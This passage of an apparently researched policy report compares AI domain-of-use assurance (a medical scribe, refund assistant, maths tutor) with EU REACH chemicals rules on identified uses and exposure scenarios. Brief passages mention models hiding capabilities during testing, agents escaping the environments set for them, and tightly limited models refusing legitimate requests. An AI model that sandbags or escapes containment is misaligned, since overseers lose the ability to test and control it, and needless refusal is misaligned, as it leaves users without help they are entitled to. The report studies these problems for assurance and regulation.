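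1. The ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. If the software mishears patients with strong accents, they carry more of the risk and get less of the benefit, and somebody has to justify that or fix it.
2. The system argument covers the scribe together with the doctor, the room and the patient record. It has to show that the system is safe both inside its operating context and outside it. A hazard inside might be a note that omits an allergy, and the resulting requirement might be that the doctor confirms allergies and doses one by one. Outside it might be a consultation through an interpreter, where the scribe should stop and tell the doctor to take notes.
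3. The argument for the purpose-specific model covers the parts made for this task. It turns the system's requirements into measurable ones and shows that the test recordings represent real consultations. If the scribe uses retrieval, the justification for it can go here.
4. The argument for the general-purpose model covers capabilities and safeguards that don't depend on the consulting room, with evidence from the developer's evaluations and outside audits.

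Each claim about the model should trace back to a way a patient could be harmed. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier AI system that recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can injure a patient. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases, and the system recommended them in 35%. Its developers added a training penalty for sudden dose changes and changed one of the model's inputs, which reduced the figure to 8%.

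They could do this because they trained the model themselves. A hospital that builds on a closed general-purpose model can't change its training in this way. The hospital could instead use separate software to hold back any large change the model recommends until a doctor confirms it. This might be safer anyway, since the retrained system still recommended sudden changes more often than the clinicians had made them.

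### Doubts about the model underneath

A product's maker may know the product's task thoroughly but know little about the model it uses. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) point out in *What's Your Context* that car makers are used to following a learned component from data collection to testing, whereas the buyer of a general-purpose model has no say over its data or training. They add that the development of such models can be too complex for established, context-specific assurance methods.

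Testing the finished product helps, but it becomes impractical when dangerous mistakes must be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a scribe makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a million consultations, testers would need about three million consultations without one, and a person would have to check them all. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the most critical systems must fail less than once in a billion demands, and that meeting this standard also requires engineers to understand how the system works.

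Some doubts concern behaviour that isn't specific to any one product. Habli and colleagues mention models that hide their capabilities during testing. If the scribe's model did that, the hospital's own tests would be less reliable, however closely they matched real consultations. Habli and colleagues think developers should show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave this way, and leave the assessment of safety until someone has specified the context of use.

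A product's written limits may also fail to hold when the model can act on its own. In 2026, AI agents acted outside the environments their developers had set for them, so a company that narrows an agent should check that the limits hold as well as write them down.

### What narrowing gives back, and its price

Narrowing comes closer than any other substitute to serving all five functions of a domain. The refund example showed how it helps with hazards and tests. The hazard analysis must still cover what the model might do besides process refunds, which the maker of an ordinary refund program can ignore.

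Self-checking works well when the limit depends on a fact in the shop's database, but less well when it depends on a message's topic. The model has to judge whether a message is really about a refund, and OffTopicEval's disguised questions show how often a model can get such judgements wrong.

The designer also has to choose what each product does at the edge of its domain, since refusal suits the shop but not the car. For agents, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested a very simple measure, telling them in the system prompt that they may quit. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But the instruction is still a request that the model may not follow, and quitting is the wrong response if somebody needs help at once. Baracaldo describes a conflict between one rule that stops an agent from sending emails and another that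 tells it to alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. Hospitals handle similar conflicts in their records systems with "break-the-glass" rules, which let a doctor open a normally restricted chart in an emergency.

Narrowing also makes responsibility clearer, because a company that sells a refund assistant or a scribe has said what the product is for. But the developer of the underlying model still controls much that the company can't inspect, so dividing responsibility between them works only if the developer shares evidence and gives notice of changes.

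Narrowing a model to one product gives up the generality that made it attractive. Every product needs its own analysis, tests and guards, so a firm with 50 products needs 50 sets, even if one model runs them all. Users also lose access to help the model could give. The refund assistant has to turn away a customer who asks whether a face cream contains nuts, although the model could probably answer. Tighter limits can also make a model refuse some legitimate requests, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did.

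Narrowing a model to one product does not restrict the general chatbot, which people will go on using. If a hospital's AI assistant declines to discuss a patient's blood test, the patient can paste the results into ChatGPT, where the hospital's limits do not apply.

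## Declared uses and exposure scenarios in EU chemicals law

The maker of an industrial solvent is in much the same position as the developer of a general-purpose model. Customers use the solvent to clean engine parts, thin paint or soften old glue, and the maker does not see them do it. Since 2007, European law has required suppliers to assess the uses they know about, and many business customers to assess any other uses.

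The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), is based on the principle that companies that make, import or use a substance must ensure it doesn't harm people or the environment. These duties apply to each company the substance passes to, so the law can work even if the substance has more than one purpose.

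### What a supplier has to declare

A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The consolidated text from the European Union (2015) defines "use" broadly enough to include storing a substance or pouring it into another container.

The supplier has to deal only with "identified uses", meaning uses that a company in the supply chain intends or that a direct customer has made known to it in writing.

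ECHA's guidance assigns short codes, called use descriptors, to the uses of chemicals. Wiping metal parts with a solvent in a factory would come under PROC 10, which covers rolling and brushing, while industrial spraying is PROC 7. A separate code, PC 35, marks washing and cleaning products. The process codes help predict exposure, because an assessor can enter the code and the solvent's volatility into a standard model and get a first estimate of how much a worker will breathe in. The AI Act's classes of context are not linked to the amount of harm in this way.

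A supplier of 10 tonnes or more of a substance a year must also write a chemical safety report. The report starts with the substance's dangers, such as poisoning, fire, harm to wildlife, and a tendency to persist and build up in living things. If the substance is hazardous, the supplier must estimate people's exposure in every identified use and judge whether the risk is under control.

Each estimate depends on an exposure scenario, meaning the conditions in which people use the substance and the measures that limit their exposure. A scenario for spraying might include the hours per day, the ventilation, the type of gloves and what to do with the waste. Exposure scenarios are the closest equivalent in chemicals law to a car's operational design domain (ODD).

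The supplier attaches the exposure scenarios to the safety data sheet, a document with 16 fixed headings that business customers receive free of charge. If new information about a hazard appears, the supplier must send a revised sheet to everyone it has supplied in the previous 12 months. Developers of AI models often announce new versions publicly but seldom tell each customer how the changes affect the safety of that customer's use.

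### A solvent in three workplaces

Suppose a company sells a solvent, and rats breathed it for 90 days with no ill effects at concentrations up to 1,250 milligrams per cubic metre of air. ECHA's usual method divides that figure by 2.5 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by 5 because some workers are more sensitive than others, and by 2 because a working life is longer than 90 days. Without some finer adjustments, the result is 50 mg/m³, a safe level for workers that toxicologists call a derived no-effect level.

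The supplier then compares each use with that level:

| Use | Exposure (mg/m³) | Exposure divided by safe level |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 20 | 0.4 |
| Spraying | 120 | 2.4 |
| Spraying, with a fan that extracts 90% of the vapour | 12 | 0.24 |

Control counts as adequate if the ratio is 1 or less and the chance of a fire or explosion is negligible. The supplier can therefore support wiping without special equipment, but spraying only with extraction.

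*Risk characterisation*, a summary from the French national research organisation CNRS, explains that assessors calculate the risk assuming the stated measures are in place. The ratio of 0.24 therefore applies to a workshop with a working fan. If a clogged filter reduces extraction to 50%, exposure rises to 60 mg/m³ and the ratio to 1.2. The fan has to remove at least 58% of the vapour to keep the ratio at 1 or below.

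A workshop can also differ from the scenario and still be safe. Suppose its fan removes only 80% of the vapour, but its painters spray for half the shift. They breathe 24 mg/m³ while spraying, which averages 12 mg/m³ over the full shift, the same as in the scenario. ECHA's guidance calls this adjustment scaling and allows it where the supplier has provided a method.

### When a customer does something else

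A furniture restorer might want to dip whole chairs into an open tank of the solvent, a use the supplier never considered. REACH gives the restorer the right to report this use to the supplier in writing, with enough detail for the supplier to write an exposure scenario, such as the size of the tank, the temperature and the ventilation. The supplier must then assess the use before the next delivery or within a month of the request, whichever is later.

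If the supplier finds that it can't support dipping for health or environmental reasons, it must send those reasons in writing to the restorer and ECHA, and include them with any further solvent it delivers to the restorer. Dipping becomes a use that the supplier advises against.

The restorer may still dip chairs, but must normally write its own chemical safety report first. The same duty applies to any business customer that works outside the conditions of the scenario it received. According to REACH Online's *ANNEX XII*, the restorer has to document in the report that it controls the risks of a use the data sheet doesn't cover, and that users further down the chain can control them too.

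Customers usually have 12 months to finish the report. The Irish regulator, the HSA, explains in *Downstream Users* that they keep it themselves but must tell ECHA within six months that they intend to prepare one. Some firms choose to write a report to keep their process secret. A firm that uses less than a tonne a year is exempt, but it still has to consider the risks, take suitable precautions and, in some cases, tell ECHA that it is relying on the exemption.

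Anyone in the supply chain who learns of a new hazard must also tell their supplier, whatever the substance is used for. If the paint shop finds that no fan on the market removes 90% of the vapour, it must report that too, because this finding calls the supplier's recommended measures into question.

### What writers on AI have taken from chemicals law

Several writers have borrowed other parts of chemicals law. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), proposed as a thought experiment that companies register AI systems for well-defined applications such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs as chemical companies do. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for registering models, cites ECHA's introduction to REACH. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH's definitions of research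 and development to help interpret how the AI Act treats models that companies use internally.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that developers may need to set safe operating parameters for the firms that build on their models, much as food additives come with directions for use. Its chemical example is the EU's rules on substances that can be made into explosives, a law separate from the one that requires exposure scenarios. An AI scheme based only on exposure scenarios would likewise need separate rules for buyers who intend harm.

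Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would limit the purposes for which a trained model may be used, although they start from data protection law. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), they object that companies can often reuse a trained model for other purposes, including harmful ones, with few legal barriers.

None of these writers appears to have proposed identified uses and exposure scenarios as a substitute for the operational design domain that a general-purpose model lacks. The comparison below is this report's own.

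### A maths tutor under the same rules

A company that wants to build a maths tutor for 14- to 16-year-olds could write to the model's developer and describe the use. Pupils would receive feedback but no grades, a calculator program would do the sums, and teachers could read every conversation. The developer would test the model in those conditions, including what it does when a pupil says something worrying. The developer would then either publish a scenario for the tutor or advise against the use and explain why to the company and the regulator.

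If a school gave the tutor to nine-year-olds, that use would fall outside the scenario. The school or the company would then have to ask the developer to cover younger children or do an assessment itself.

The AI Act already requires some of this. The table shows what each REACH step might become for a model, alongside the Act's nearest equivalent.

| Step in REACH | Counterpart for a model | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
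|---|---|---|
| Identified uses | Tasks that the developer has assessed | The developer states the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into |
| Exposure scenario for each use | The users, tools, data and human checks that make the use safe | General information on capabilities, limitations and integration |
| Use advised against, with reasons | An excluded use, with the test results behind it | The acceptable-use policy, with no reasons |
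| Right to make a use known | A deployer asks for an assessment | None |
| Customer assesses an uncovered use | A deployer assesses its own use | Full provider duties, but only if the new use is high-risk |
| New hazards go back up the chain | Deployers tell the developer about failures | Deployers of high-risk systems tell the system's provider |

Under the documentation duty, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The documentation must include the acceptable-use policy, the licence, the formats and maximum length of inputs, and information about the training data. This would help the tutoring company's programmers connect the model, but they wouldn't learn from it how often the model explains fractions wrongly to a 14-year-old, because the developer doesn't have to assess any particular product.

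Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model is among the most capable. REACH makes no such exception for substances supplied free of charge, which it treats as placed on the market. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most capable models, goes a little further than the Act. Signatories recognise that, when assessing the most serious risks, it is important to work with the companies that license, modify or build on their models, and that this may involve agreements to share information.

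### Changing a system's purpose

Under the AI Act, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. This rule is the Act's nearest equivalent to the restorer's safety report. If the school started using the tutor's scores for final grades, it could become the provider of a high-risk system.

The AI Act's rule applies only when the new use is on the Act's high-risk list, whereas the duty under REACH starts when a customer uses a substance outside the stated conditions. Giving the tutor to nine-year-olds would therefore not trigger the AI Act's rule, although younger children might believe wrong answers more easily.

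The two laws also treat a supplier's refusal differently. When somebody becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose, the original provider must normally give them the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company can therefore avoid this duty by forbidding high-risk uses, without testing any of them. The solvent supplier can't refuse the furniture restorer's request as easily, because it must assess dipping before advising against it.

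Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But a company can change what a model is for without any training, by writing a paragraph of instructions. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for "federated compliance", which would spread the legal work among the companies involved when a general-purpose model is modified.

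*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned that customers who adapt a general-purpose AI service might acquire legal duties without the capacity or expertise to fulfil them. REACH reduces this problem for small firms by giving them a ready-made exposure scenario and exempting those that use very little of a substance. A school that uses an AI tutor has no comparable scenario or exemption.

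Kaminski and Selbst (2026) help explain why the AI Act covers this area so unevenly. Its core follows European product safety law, and lawmakers added the provisions on general-purpose AI later. Product safety law works well for a finished product with a specific purpose, such as a lift. A general-purpose model is more like the solvent, which is dangerous or harmless depending on how people use it.

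### No concentration and no fixed substance

The solvent calculation works because the vapour in a paint shop and the safe level are measured in the same unit, so a hygienist can compare them. Nobody has a similar unit for exposure to a model. A developer can count how many people use the tutor, but halving the number of pupils would only halve the number of wrong explanations. Each remaining pupil would be as likely to get one as before, whereas halving the vapour makes every painter safer.

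Most chemicals have a level below which they do no harm, but certain substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA may carry a small risk at any dose. ECHA has a practical guide to help registrants assess the risks of substances without a threshold. For these substances, assessors can judge whether the controls are strict enough, or calculate an exposure at which the risk is very low. ECHA's guidance has mentioned one extra cancer per 100,000 workers as a possible benchmark.

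So regulators could still use a scheme like REACH for models despite the lack of a threshold, by asking for a sufficiently low rate of dangerous answers in each scenario. The difficulty is measuring a very low rate, as with the medical scribe.

Chemists can also tell whether two batches contain the same substance. Under REACH, a new registrant may rely on earlier test summaries only if it has the earlier registrant's permission and shows that its substance is the same, including its purity and the nature of its impurities. AI developers update their models every few months, and a customer may train a model further or change its instructions. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before the old scenarios stop applying. If every version counted as a new substance, developers would have to repeat all their assessments several times a year.

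The greatest practical difference between chemicals and AI agents may be that an agent can respond to its containment. REACH requires much less data on some substances that factories use up in making others, if companies rigorously contain them and only trained, authorised staff handle them. An agent that runs in an isolated environment for vetted users looks like a candidate for similar treatment, but agents have sometimes got out of such environments. Engineers testing one have to allow for the agent looking for a way out, which they don't have to do when they test a pipe for leaks.

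REACH focuses on single substances rather than combined exposure, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). A painter who breathes two solvents, each at 0.6 of its safe level, passes both assessments. But if the solvents affect the body in the same way, the combined exposure is 1.2 times the safe level. In August 2026, the Commission's environment department highlighted research on a correction for this, but EU law doesn't require one. Assessing each topic separately could similarly miss the risk in the student's conversation that moved from homework to medication to self-harm.

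### People at home

REACH defines a downstream user as someone who uses a substance in industrial or professional work, so a consumer, such as a person cleaning a bicycle in a garage, has no duty to assess the substance or write a chemical safety report. Suppliers generally don't have to send consumers a safety data sheet either, as long as they give them enough information to protect themselves, usually on a label.

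The work therefore falls on the companies. If the supplier intends the solvent for household use, that is an identified use, and the safety report has to cover it. The usual method is also more cautious for the public, because it divides by 10 instead of 5 to allow for children, older people and those who are ill. That would lower the safe level for the invented solvent to 25 mg/m³, even before allowing for longer exposure at home. Wiping, with an exposure of 20 mg/m³, would then have a ratio of exposure to safe level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Spraying would be ruled out, since few people have an extraction fan in the garage. The supplier might sell the public a ready-soaked cloth but no spray can.

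This rule would be demanding if applied to a general chatbot. A patient who pastes a blood test into ChatGPT is a consumer and has no duty to write a report. OpenAI both supplies the model and provides it directly to the patient, and it knows that people ask about their health. Under rules like those in REACH, it would have to treat explaining medical results as an identified use and either state the conditions that make it safe or advise against it.

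OpenAI couldn't put most of those conditions on a label. Some patients will ignore a sentence telling them to show the answer to a doctor, just as some people ignore a label telling them to open a window. The ready-soaked cloth is a better model because its design limits exposure. A chatbot could ask for the laboratory's normal range before commenting on a result, and direct the patient to urgent care when a value is far outside that range.

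### What the scheme adds to a domain

When a supplier lists its identified uses, it decides which uses to investigate and limits the exposure part of its hazard analysis to them. REACH sets out what happens outside those uses. A customer can follow the supplier's exposure scenario, ask the supplier to cover a new use, write its own report or find another supplier. This procedure is clearer about the edge of the domain than an acceptable-use policy is, and it assigns each part of the work to somebody.

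REACH does little to help a system check that it is inside the domain. With a solvent, the paint shop has to check that the fan is running. A model could do some of this checking itself where software can confirm a condition, such as a pupil's school year or the presence of the calculator program.

The procedure also takes weeks or months, which suits a restorer planning a new tank but not a conversation that changes subject in a few minutes. Exposure scenarios would therefore work for companies that build products on a model, and would need immediate safeguards alongside.

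### How well REACH works

When a company registers a substance, ECHA checks within about three weeks that the file is complete, but does not assess the quality of the data. It later examines a sample of files more closely. The law originally required it to examine at least 5% of files in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. ECHA has often found that the files it examines lack required safety information. It selects many of them because it expects gaps, so the share of all files with gaps is probably lower.

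EHN's *EU chemical regulation REACH faces obstacles despite successes* says that complex processes and reliance on industry's own data slow efforts to reduce risk. It also credits REACH with significant results, including bans on bisphenol A in certain products. Public authorities can override suppliers' assessments by restricting a substance. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more in the final stages.

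What customers do with the scenarios is much less clear. With scenarios attached, a safety data sheet for a common solvent can run to a hundred pages or more, and a small paint shop may use dozens of products. AI developers would have the same trouble if they wrote a scenario for each of 10,000 tasks. The Commission's planned revision of REACH was meant to address the paperwork. *Projects & Resources*, from the trade association European Outdoor Group, lists simpler, digital communication in the supply chain among the revision's aims.

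The Commission is not going ahead with that revision, which it had promised in 2020 and postponed several times. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025, and Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that there would be no proposal. According to a 2026 document on the Council of the EU's website, reopening the law would create prolonged uncertainty when the industry needs stability. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

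The Commission still plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which doesn't require a vote on a new law. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* adds that Roswall promised better enforcement at the EU's borders and in its markets. As of September 2026, it was not yet clear which amendments the Commission would propose.

Inspectors can hang an air sampler in a paint shop for a day and find out whether the painters' exposure is within the scenario, even if the supplier's paperwork is poor. To check a school's AI tutor, they would need its logs, permission to read children's conversations, and an agreed way to decide which of its explanations were wrong.
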